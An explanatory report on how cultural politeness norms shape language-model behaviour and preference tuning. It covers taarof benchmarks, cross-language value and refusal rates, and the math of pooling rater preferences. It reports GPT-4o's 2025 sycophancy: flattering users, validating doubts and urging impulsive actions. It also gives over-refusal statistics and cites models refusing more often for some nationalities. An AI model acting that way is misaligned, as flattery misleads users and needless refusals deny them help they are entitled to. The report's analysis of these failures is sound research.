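| | Correct when taarof is expected | Correct when taarof is out of place |
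|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 tuned on Persian text. When custom called for taarof, they did about as well as people with no Iranian background. Llama 3 scored highest, and Dorna came just behind at 40.7 percent, so training on Persian text did not help. The human baselines are rough because each group had only eleven people. Native speakers departed from the expected behaviour almost one time in five, so a perfect score would mean following the custom more strictly than Iranians do.

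Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6 to 68.6 percent and GPT-4o's by 33 points. The English versions stated that the scene was in Iran, but this made little difference for the larger models. These models had evidently learned much of the custom but mostly applied it when the conversation was in Persian. An Iranian who writes to the same model in English would therefore get responses that follow different norms of politeness.

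A general measure of politeness can miss violations of a particular culture's norms. Polite Guard, an automatic classifier, rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's answers as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent did what taarof, the Iranian custom of ritual offers and refusals, required. A rater from outside Iran might well make the same mistake, since accepting a free taxi ride with thanks seems polite.

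Some answers were also right for bad reasons. GPT-4o met the expected behaviour in 43.6 percent of scenarios when the user was a woman and 30.9 percent when the user was a man. In one scenario, it insisted on paying for dinner on the grounds that men customarily pay, although the custom there applies regardless of sex. A rater who checks only whether the model offered to pay would reward an answer based on a stereotype.

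Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach Llama 3 the custom. They kept 105 scenarios for testing and built 532 training examples from the other 345. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, helped considerably, and DPO, which trains on comparisons, helped more:

| Llama 3 8B on the test scenarios | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 37.2% | 63.0% | 43.8% |
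| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% | 63.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |

Adding twelve worked examples to the prompt, without any training, raised the first figure to 57.6 percent. After DPO, the model handled 62 of the 78 taarof scenarios correctly, up from 29 and close to the native speakers' rate. It also improved slightly where taarof was out of place, from 17 to 19 of 27, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

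This is good evidence that a few hundred examples can teach a model a local convention. It is weaker evidence for using local raters, because the standard came from written descriptions of taarof that native speakers checked, not from a vote among Iranians. GPT-4 also helped write the training examples and graded the results. Each test ended after one reply, though real taarof takes several rounds. The scenarios were all set in Iran, so the scores don't measure whether the tuned model would also apply taarof to people from other cultures.

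No scores for newer models seem to have appeared. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) still cites the 2025 results. Those results are for models that are now several generations old, and current models may do much better.

The closest later test is in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026), which tested seven small open models on 81 Persian customs and superstitions, including taarof. Most of the models accepted almost any plausible behaviour. Some approved of both standing up when elders arrive and staying seated for comfort. Llama 3.1 8B correctly rejected 73 percent of violations, but Dorna2, a version with further training on Persian text, rejected only 30 percent, so training a model on more text in a language does not necessarily teach it to recognise when someone has broken that culture's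 rules.

### How strong is "quite"?

People who share a language can also disagree about how severe a criticism is. Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, asked 23 people in Britain and 26 in the United States how strong they found remarks such as "quite difficult" or "very helpful". "Quite" weakened a remark more for British readers than for Americans, but only with negative words such as "boring". "Very" was stronger for the British.

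A greater expectation of politeness does not seem to explain why the British discount such words. When the researchers rewrote the remarks as a narrator's descriptions, so that nobody in the scene had a reason to be polite, the difference in "quite" remained. A statistical model that let the two countries give different weight to kindness fit the answers no better than one that treated them alike. The fit improved when the model let the countries differ in either the literal meanings of the words or how they weigh informativeness against the effort of adding a word.

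If "quite high" works like the phrases tested in the experiment, an answer that calls the café's rent "quite high" gives a British owner a milder warning than it gives an American owner. Raters in both countries might find the wording courteous, so changing the manner of an answer can change what readers take it to mean. The experiment measured what people understood, not which phrasing they would prefer from a chatbot.

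Politeness norms also differ among English speakers. Elsweiler and colleagues cite a comparison of students' emails to university staff, in which British students showed deference while Australians addressed their lecturers as equals. According to Mehta and colleagues, Zhao and Hawkins found that language models writing in English relied too heavily on hedging and indirectness, even where people preferred to build rapport. A developer who hears that a model is too blunt for one country should therefore check whether it is also too guarded for another.

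### How people decline

Whether a model declines a request, which depends on its refusal threshold, is a separate decision from how it words the refusal. Suppose a user asks for help forging a doctor's note. One model answers that this would unfortunately be difficult, and another answers that forgery is fraud and it won't help. They use different wording but have the same threshold. A third model that expresses grave misgivings and then writes the note has a different threshold, even if it sounds like the first.

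In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts and assessed whether the models complied separately from how they refused. They first recorded whether a model delivered what the user had asked for, regardless of how it described its response. The models complied fully 17 percent of the time and partly 4 percent. The researchers classified the reason given (none, inability, company policy or ethics) and the phrasing only when a model did not comply. Most refusals were explicit and moralizing, and the models more often made amends by suggesting something safer than by apologizing or showing sympathy.

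The reason a model gives for refusing does not fit neatly under either the wording of the refusal or the threshold for refusing. A model could decline the same request by saying "I can't do that", "my guidelines forbid it" or "that would be wrong", but it passes judgement on the user only in the third case. People in some cultures might object to that judgement but fully agree that the model should decline.

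The evidence on how people refuse one another is better, at least for Japan and the United States. The linguist Leslie Beebe and her colleagues found that Japanese speakers, compared with Americans, apologized more to people of higher status and less to people of lower status, and often gave vaguer excuses. Takahashi and Beebe followed this up in *The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English* with 80 people: 20 Japanese writing in Japanese, 20 Americans writing in English and 40 Japanese writing in English. Each filled in the missing line in 12 scenes, declining requests, invitations, offers and suggestions from people of higher, equal or lower status.

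Americans who turned down dinner at a friend's house typically said something positive, then expressed regret, gave an excuse and said thank you. Japanese speakers usually apologized and went straight to the excuse. When a cleaning woman offered to pay for a vase she had broken, Americans told her once not to worry, while the Japanese tended to tell her twice, with a remark in between such as "Things with shapes eventually break". Japanese participants often kept these patterns when writing in English, and the researchers note that opening with regret sounds "a little abrupt to the American ear". Someone can therefore bring Japanese expectations to a conversation entirely in English.

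These findings are about forty years old and come from written questionnaires, mostly filled in by students. In *The pragmatics of refusals in English and Japanese*, Ebsworth and Kodama used live role-plays with eight pairs of women from each country. Both groups softened their refusals and worked them out over several turns, and Americans often proposed another plan. These results suggest that the usual contrast between blunt Americans and indirect Japanese is too simple, and that raters who compare single replies miss much of what makes a refusal acceptable.

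Indirect refusals can also cause conflict when the listener mistakes them for agreement. Takahashi and Beebe retell a story in which President Nixon asked the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, to limit textile exports. Sato answered *zensho shimasu*, and Nixon heard the literal translation, "I'll take care of it". The phrase was a Japanese politician's polite no, and Nixon became very angry when nothing happened.

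A chatbot could cause the same confusion. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) introduces a Japanese test in which some wrong options are direct refusals that are grammatical but socially inappropriate. The test excludes any item on which annotator agreement falls below 0.6, so it covers conventions with fairly broad support. But if a model declines to say whether two medicines are safe together, the user needs to know that it has declined, and a hint may not be enough.

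### How users judge a chatbot's refusal

There is very little evidence on how users in different countries judge a chatbot's refusals, and the most relevant studies recruited only people in the United States. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the form of a refusal influenced users' perceptions more than anything else, and users preferred partial compliance, in which the model gives part of the help requested. Leading models rarely responded that way, and reward models rarely scored it highly, so preference tuning may be steering models away from what these users wanted. The researchers warn that people in other cultures may see refusals differently. Partial compliance also changes how much help the user gets, not just how the refusal is worded.

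*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) examines refusals in conversations about mental health, again with participants in the United States. It notes that crisis services and ways of seeking help vary widely between countries. A reply that declines to counsel someone and recommends a hotline could help a person in Chicago but not one in a place without a hotline, even if its tone suits both.

None of this research can show where the refusal threshold should be, because people who decline dinner invitations differently may agree completely about forged medical notes. Safety ratings are more relevant, and Saakyan and colleagues found a small share of items in them that divided groups of countries.

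Models can also apply different refusal thresholds to different nationalities without any good reason. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) assigned models a nationality and asked what emotions various events would cause. GPT-4o mini never refused, while Llama 3.2 refused most often. For the same events, models refused more often when assigned Asia-Pacific nationalities than those of any other region, and North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine accounted for a disproportionate share of refusals. Some of the refused questions were about family or friendship, and a more courteous refusal would do little for users who wanted an answer to them.

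## What cultural differences and complaints have appeared in deployed models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments where researchers choose the prompts. Companies can also study what their chatbots tell actual users. Anthropic did so in 2026 and found that its Claude models answer more warmly in some languages and more critically in others. Several companies publish refusal rates, and users have complained loudly about a Chinese catchphrase and about flattery. It is much easier to show that these things happened than to show that raters' norms caused them.

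### Claude in twenty languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample includes roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) with the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. The researchers use "value" to mean a quality that an answer displays, such as encouragement or accuracy, and make no claim about what the model believes.

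The researchers started with 3,307 value terms that an earlier Anthropic study had found in Claude's answers, and grouped them by hand into 339 broader ones. A Claude model then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. Because 339 labels are hard to compare across 20 languages, the researchers used dimensionality reduction, which replaces many variables with a few by finding which ones tend to occur together. For example, warm answers are often also encouraging and positive, and less often rigorous. Those labels can therefore share one axis, with each conversation placed closer to the end whose values it displays more.

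| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages with the strongest lean |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | Accommodation; harm reduction | Arabic (deference), English (caution) |
| Warmth vs. rigor | Encouragement; accuracy | Hindi and Arabic (warmth), English and Russian (rigor) |
| Depth vs. brevity | Nuance; compliance | English (depth), Arabic (brevity) |
| Candor vs. execution | Intellectual humility; results orientation | Dutch (candor), Indonesian (execution) |

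Hindi speakers might ask Claude about different things than Russian speakers do, so the researchers adjusted for each conversation's task and topic, and for the values the user expressed. If a user writes affectionately and Claude replies in kind, the adjustment should remove that effect. It may also remove some real adaptation to culture, since how a user writes is one of the clearest signs of how they expect Claude to reply. Two conversations can share a topic label and still be quite different, so the adjustment probably misses some differences between users.

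Languages differed most on warmth versus rigor and on candor versus execution. They differed less on the other two axes, so the findings that Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English reflect smaller differences. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humor and more often affirmed people's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Candor here meant that Claude admitted its own errors, which it could do while being very gentle about the user's. The Dutch result is therefore not evidence that Claude matched the Dutch reputation for bluntness.

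In an example from Anthropic that resembles the café case, a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker each ask Claude about the same business plan in their own language, and the feedback could leave one with a higher opinion of the plan than the other. This would be harmless if the Hindi speaker got something like answer C, which is considerate but still says that the café cannot survive at this rent. It would be a serious failing if they got answer B, which buries the warning under praise. The warmth-rigor axis cannot distinguish these cases because it records only the balance between warmth and rigor, and an answer can have both. But correcting a detail changes the substance of an answer, so the languages probably differ in more than manner.

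Anthropic calls the gaps between the three models small compared with the variation from one conversation to the next. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 standard deviations towards warmth, and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.10 towards rigor. If scores follow a bell curve, a random Sonnet conversation would be warmer than a random Opus one about 58 percent of the time. Few users would notice a gap of that size in a single exchange.

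According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes capture only about 15 percent of the variation that remains after the adjustments. This figure measures how well four numbers summarize 339 labels, not how much language matters. The other 85 percent could include further differences between languages that the axes miss.

The labelling is a bigger worry because the labeller, Sonnet 4.6, was one of the three models under study. If it labels ordinary courtesy as warmth in Hindi but not in English, the languages will seem to differ even where the answers do not. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and ran a test on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but it could not rule out some remaining bias, The Decoder reports. Translation is also an imperfect check. A translator working from English into Korean has to choose a verb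 ending that the English doesn't specify, so even an unbiased labeller might find a different degree of deference in the Korean.

Language is also a rough stand-in for culture. Grouping users by language puts Arabic speakers in Morocco and Oman together, and puts Indians who write to Claude in English with Americans. The second problem is significant, since half of the Indian respondents in Meta's five-country survey read the material in English.

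Anthropic says it does not yet know which properties of its training data drive the differences. It suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data, and that some languages' data might contain more professional writing, which displays different values from casual writing. These suggestions apply to both pretraining and later tuning, so rater norms are only one of several possible causes. The study compared only finished models. Testing the same model in each language before and after preference tuning would help narrow down the cause, because raters could not have caused a gap that existed before tuning.

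Opus 4.6 leaned slightly towards deference (0.09 standard deviations), while its successor, Opus 4.7, leaned towards caution (0.24). Anthropic thinks its decisions about character training probably contributed to such differences. This makes it more plausible that tuning could also widen or narrow the gap between Hindi and Russian, but doesn't show that tuning created the gap.

Weak command of a language looks like a less convincing explanation for these differences in current models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports that Claude Fable 5.2's test scores are 99.4 percent of its English score in Hindi, 99.6 percent in Arabic and 99.2 percent in Swahili. Fable 5.2 was not in the study of values, but if it turns out to be just as much warmer in Hindi, its developers will need an explanation other than poor Hindi.

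Anthropic does not know how much of the variation between languages is desirable. Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, or its training may have worked less well in some languages than in others. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it should express, does not specify how those values should vary across languages. The researchers propose asking speakers of each language what they want. Meta's survey suggests that answers will vary widely within every language, so even if Hindi speakers preferred warmth on average, many would still rather hear about practical matters such as the rent.

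### Refusals across languages

Anthropic also says its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, show differences between languages in how Claude handles sensitive requests. The main figures in recent cards combine all the languages into one rate, which makes such differences hard to see.

In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. One set of prompts asked for something harmful, and the other touched on sensitive subjects but deserved an answer, so refusing those counts as over-refusal. Anthropic ran each model both with no added instructions, as developers can use it through the API, and with the system prompt (standing instructions) it uses on Claude.ai.

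| Model | Setting | Harmless responses to harmful prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | API | 94.67% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | API | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | API | 96.67% | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude.ai | 99.20% | 1.54% |

By these figures, over-refusal has become rare, but one language could still have a much higher rate than the combined figure. If each language supplied the same number of prompts, Fable 5.1's 0.34 percent on Claude.ai could reflect a rate of 0.34 percent in every language, or about 2.4 percent in Hindi and zero in the other six. Only the API rate of zero rules out such a concentration, because it means that no language had more than a negligible refusal rate.

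Some evidence suggests that the gaps between languages are small. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences across the same seven languages on harmful prompts, with an overall harmless response rate of 97.84 percent. Over-refusal was 0.06 percent, compared with 0.71 percent for Opus 4.6. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table because Anthropic revises its tests between cards.

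Raters' norms cannot explain the difference between the API and Claude.ai, because the underlying model is the same. Written instructions alone raised Fable 5.1's harmless response rate by almost five points and introduced a few over-refusals. A company can therefore change a model's refusal threshold without collecting new rater judgements. Rater norms may still have influenced the original threshold, as may the company's usage policy and the model's other training.

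These rates also measure agreement with Anthropic's policy, which is the standard in all seven languages, so they don't show whether people in Seoul or Cairo would set the same limits. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 came from prompts about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to give an injection dose but described how to make injecting safer. The graders, who were deliberately strict, counted such procedural detail as a failure. The answer resembles the partial compliance that American users preferred in *Let Them Down Easy!*. Governments differ sharply on whether health workers should give such advice, so a single pass-or-fail label applies one side's view to everyone.

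Other companies' published figures are older or less detailed. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a test on several thousand harmful prompts in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. Grok 4.1, which xAI has since replaced, answered 7 percent of them when it reasoned before replying and 5 percent when it did not, again with all languages combined. If each language had an equal share of the prompts, a model that answered every prompt in one language and none in the others would score 17 percent, so the combined figures rule out total failure in one language but not substantial differences between languages.

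Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports the tone of refusals separately from unjustified refusals, which roughly matches the distinction between manner and the refusal threshold. But it gives both only as changes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.8 percent for tone and 10.4 percent for unjustified refusals, and it gives a single figure for safety across multiple languages, a change of 0.1 percent. Readers can't work out the actual rate in any language from these numbers. Refusals score better on the tone test if they sound objective, which is also a social convention. A refusal that seems objective in English could seem curt in Japanese, where the speakers in Takahashi and Beebe's study usually began with an apology.

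A test's choice of topics can also reflect one country's assumptions. In its October 2026 model summaries, Anthropic (2026) describes a check of political even-handedness that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposing perspectives, such as a Democratic and a Republican view of healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9 percent on the API. That result is reassuring for Americans but is weak evidence of how the model would treat rival parties in India or Brazil, where the political divisions are different.

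### "I will catch you steadily"

Complaints can uncover problems that no company thought to test for. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese* relays 2026 reporting by WIRED's Zeyi Yang that ChatGPT keeps telling Chinese speakers 我会稳稳地接住你, literally "I will catch you steadily". The sentence signals a willingness to talk about someone's feelings. A freer translation is "I'll hold you steadily through whatever comes", but Chinese speakers apparently find the sentiment irritating in any translation. The habit became a meme, and some people drew ChatGPT as a giant airbag ready to break somebody's fall.

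Users also noticed 砍一刀, roughly "help me cut the price once", advertising copy from the Chinese shopping platform Pinduoduo. The jokes are good evidence that many people recognized these habits, but we can't infer from them how often ChatGPT used either phrase or whether most Chinese users minded.

The explanation is more speculative. Wilkins writes that the cause may be "mode collapse", in which a model settles on a narrow range of outputs. The people who judge text for training may unknowingly favour familiar phrases, which tuning then makes hard to dislodge. Max Spero, cofounder of the AI-detection company Pangram, adds that developers do not know how to teach a model that a good line stops being good when it appears ten times. Spero was speaking as an outsider, and neither his remark nor the theory is based on an examination of OpenAI's training data.

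The theory is plausible because preference tuning can exaggerate small majorities. Suppose 55 percent of raters prefer a comforting answer with the catchphrase to the same answer without it. At the exact optimum of InstructGPT's training objective, a phrase that began in one comforting answer in a thousand would end up in about 96 percent of them. Real training would not go that far, and OpenAI's current methods may be quite different, but the phrase should still become more common.

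If that is what happened, the raters could have known Chinese culture well. A rater in Chengdu who compares two answers to one distressed user might sincerely prefer the one that promises to catch the user. The phrase becomes irritating when users see it day after day, which raters who judge isolated answers don't experience. The problem would then be what developers ask raters to compare, more than whose norms the raters hold.

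Rater norms are a plausible cause of the catchphrase, but nobody has shown that they caused it. ChatGPT may instead have carried supportive language over from English into Chinese, where it sounds more sentimental, or learned the phrase from Chinese writing about counselling. Pinduoduo's slogan is hard to attribute to raters' taste for comfort, and the model probably absorbed it from the web.

### The GPT-4o rollback

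A year earlier, English-speaking users had objected to flattery in much the same way. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, Nolan (2025) collected examples from social media after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. When one user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful". The writer Tim Urban pasted in some chapters of a manuscript and said the response made him feel like Mark Twain.

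Unlike the other cases, this one has a detailed account from the company of what went wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model was too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

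OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering questions such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A simple way to combine such signals is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

Here each r is one signal's score for answer y to prompt x, and each w is the weight the developer gives that signal. Suppose the main signal scores the frank and considerate answer C one point above the flattering answer B, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score B two points above C. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, C wins by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B wins by 0.2, although the scores are the same. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's early assessment describes this kind of shift. Each change in the update had looked beneficial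 alone, but together they weakened the primary signal that had been limiting flattery. User feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, "likely" amplified the effect.

Before the launch, the small number of users who tried the new model liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers, who knew the company's written standard for model behaviour well, thought the model felt slightly off. In the terms of Röttger and colleagues, the users gave descriptive judgements and the testers something closer to prescriptive ones. OpenAI sided with the users, partly because its automated tests also looked good and none tracked sycophancy. It later called this the wrong decision. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, had guessed at the reason: flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but people hate flattery once it is everywhere.

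By OpenAI's own account, the people judging the answers probably did help cause this problem. But the account doesn't show that cultural norms were involved. It doesn't separate the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by country or language, and the complaints Nolan quotes are in English. Users in some countries may rate answers more often, or reserve a thumbs-down for worse answers, and pooling everyone's ratings would then give their habits extra influence. OpenAI has not said whether it checked for this.

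OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people "across every culture and context" were using ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". This is true but doesn't fit the incident well, because GPT-4o's flattery broke OpenAI's written rules for all users. Separate national defaults would not have fixed it if OpenAI had trained them all on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

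OpenAI's proposed remedies mostly leave the choice to individuals. Users could already write custom instructions, and the company promised several default personalities and a way to give feedback during a conversation. It also said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on the defaults, in the hope of reflecting cultural values around the world. Personal settings help users who know what they want and where to find the menu, but those who never open it still get the degree of frankness OpenAI chose.

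## What happens when raters with different norms are combined into one score?

A reward model has to give each answer one score, even when raters disagree because they follow different norms. Suppose a developer asks two groups of raters about the café plan. Group N supplies 70 percent of the raters, and 80 percent of its members prefer the blunt answer A to the flattering answer B. Group S supplies the other 30 percent, and only 10 percent of its members prefer A. Pooled support for A is then

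0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

On the Bradley-Terry scale, A scores ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36, higher than B. Suppose also that the model gave A and B equally often before tuning, and that the penalty for departing from its original behavior has a weight of 0.1. At the optimum, tuning multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.36/0.1), about 38, so the model gives A 97 percent of the time, even though 90 percent of group S prefer B.

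The share of raters recruited from each group determines this outcome. If group N supplies a share n of the raters, support for A is 0.8n + 0.1(1 − n), which exceeds one half when n exceeds 4/7, or about 57 percent.

| Group N's share of raters | Pooled support for A | How often the tuned model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 12% |
| 55% | 48.5% | 35% |
| 60% | 52% | 69% |
| 70% | 59% | 97% |

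The raters' preferences are the same in every row. A developer who hired more raters from group N because they cost less would make the model blunter without ever having discussed bluntness. The last column exaggerates the change because real training stops short of the optimum, but the direction is right.

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that averaging preferences produces answers that satisfy everyone only partly. With only A and B to choose from, the result is more lopsided, because group N nearly always gets the answer most of its members want and group S almost never does.

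In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a trained reward model. They had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with conflicting tastes and fitted one reward model to everyone's choices. The model correctly predicted one group's choices 70 percent of the time when the groups were equal in size, 49 percent when that group was outnumbered two to one, and 42 percent, worse than chance, when it was outnumbered ten to one. Real groups would probably separate less cleanly, because real raters disagree a great deal within each country, while simulated raters keep to their assigned tastes.

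### Pooling as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's culture or a bad mood. They proved that standard preference learning with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

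Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the Bradley-Terry scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate:

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z = average of P(y beats z) over z

Here σ(t) is 1/(1 + exp(−t)), r(y) is the score of answer y, and z runs over the candidates. The right side is the Borda score. The left side rises whenever r(y) rises, so the answer with the higher Borda score must also have the higher r. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

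Borda count matters once there are three candidates. Suppose the developer adds the frank but considerate answer C, and the raters split like this:

| | Group N | Group S | Pooled (70:30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Prefer A to C | 75% | 5% | 54% |
| Prefer C to B | 90% | 70% | 84% |

A beats both B and C head to head, but its Borda score is only 56.5 percent (the average of 59 and 54), while C scores 65 percent (the average of 46 and 84) and B scores 28.5 percent. The reward model therefore ranks C first. With the same penalty as before, the tuned model gives C about 92 percent of the time and A about 8 percent. If the developer removes B from the candidates, A beats C again, so the ranking of A and C depends on whether the candidates include an answer that most raters dislike.

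Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptance over depth of support. They cite the classic complaint that Borda count rewards bland options over distinctive ones. In the café case, C deserves to win because it is truthful and spares the owner's feelings. But a vague reply that offends nobody could also win under the same scoring.

A routine step in preparing data can reverse the result. When several raters judge the same pair, many developers train only on the majority's verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two contests, C wins one and B wins none, so A comes first. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) constructed training losses that approximate Copeland and other voting rules, so that a developer can choose the rule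 deliberately.

Repetition among the candidates, which is common when one model writes them all, can also change the result. If the candidates are six paraphrases of A, one B and one C, and raters split evenly between the paraphrases, A's Borda score overtakes C's. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours. It requires a definition of "near", which is hard to settle for A and C. They differ only in manner, so a measure based on substance would treat them as copies, although group S sees a large difference between them.

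Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Someone in group N who likes A best and B least can help A by claiming to prefer B to C. If 18 raters in every 100 did this, C's score would fall from 65 to 56 percent, just below A's. Paid contractors rarely care enough about café advice to lie about their preferences, but people who rate answers about a border dispute might.

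### Conditions that reward models break

Theorists in social choice, the mathematical study of collective decisions, judge voting rules by conditions the rules should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two of these conditions. Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, requires one answer to score higher than another if every rater prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking matches the majority's preference on every pair of answers, the scores follow that ranking.

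The café raters already break the second condition, because the majority ranking is A, C, B and the learned ranking is C, A, B. Following the majority would give group S the answer that almost all its members reject, even though a quarter of group N likes the alternative best and most of the rest rank it second. So it is not obvious here that the final ranking should agree with majority preferences, although *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats this as obvious.

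Breaking unanimity, which means scoring an answer lower than one that every rater likes less, is harder to defend, and Borda count never does it. A reward model can, because it cannot score every possible answer separately and must generalize from features of the text. Ge and colleagues studied models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. In a version of their counterexample, the features are bluntness and clarity. Group N values both equally, while group S dislikes bluntness and ignores clarity. For certain sets of candidate answers, the weights that best fit everyone's choices reward bluntness and give no weight to clarity. A rewrite that is one unit less blunt and two units clearer then gets a lower score than the original, even though it is one unit better on balance for each group.

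Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the problem to a limited budget. Disagreement among raters keeps the scores close together, and the few large differences that remain go to the features that decide most comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network of fixed width. Their counterexample needs 8 candidates for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10, so more flexible models seem to fail only in more elaborate cases. Nobody has shown how often the failure occurs in a commercial reward model, and perfect unanimity among many raters is rare.

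Hollender and Kraiczy are mainly concerned with voters that are written principles rather than raters. Methods such as Constitutional AI can treat each principle as a voter, and there may be only a few. An answer could then be both more helpful and less harmful than its rival but receive a lower score, so replacing raters with principles doesn't remove the need to combine judgements well. Under idealized conditions, with comparisons spread evenly over all directions in the feature space, they could guarantee that a unanimous preference is never overridden, but they could not guarantee majority consistency. Ge and colleagues instead change the rule to one based on Copeland, which guarantees both. In the café example, it would choose A.

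### What a vote leaves out

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not by how much. Suppose the 59 percent who prefer A to B barely care, while the other 41 percent find A humiliating. On a satisfaction scale from 0 to 1, suppose replacing B with A raises the first group's score by 0.1 and lowers the second's by 0.5. Average satisfaction then changes by 0.59 × 0.1 − 0.41 × 0.5, or about −0.15. If the first group gained 0.5 and the second lost 0.1, the average would rise by about 0.25. Raters who always pick the answer they like better would vote the same way in both cases.

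Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that receives only such comparisons can always rank answers by average satisfaction. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather get other information than hear about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Tuning on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which greatly harms poorer students just to save the majority a little reading. Standard preference learning ranks answers correctly if disagreement is spread evenly over all of them, like ordinary noise, but it goes wrong when particular answers divide people, as A does.

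How large can the loss be? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define distortion as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that a method actually achieves, in the worst case. They assume that raters choose more reliably when they care more, with a constant k for how reliably. If each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

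(k/2) · (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

At k = 5, a rater who finds A perfect and B worthless picks A more than 99 percent of the time, and the formula gives about 2.5. This means that in the worst case, even the best method could deliver only about two fifths of the possible satisfaction.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It drops the single score and trains the model so that no other model's answers would win more than half of their comparisons against its own. Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with k. However, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces that growth to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the model gives before tuning. When the two match, a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the optimum.

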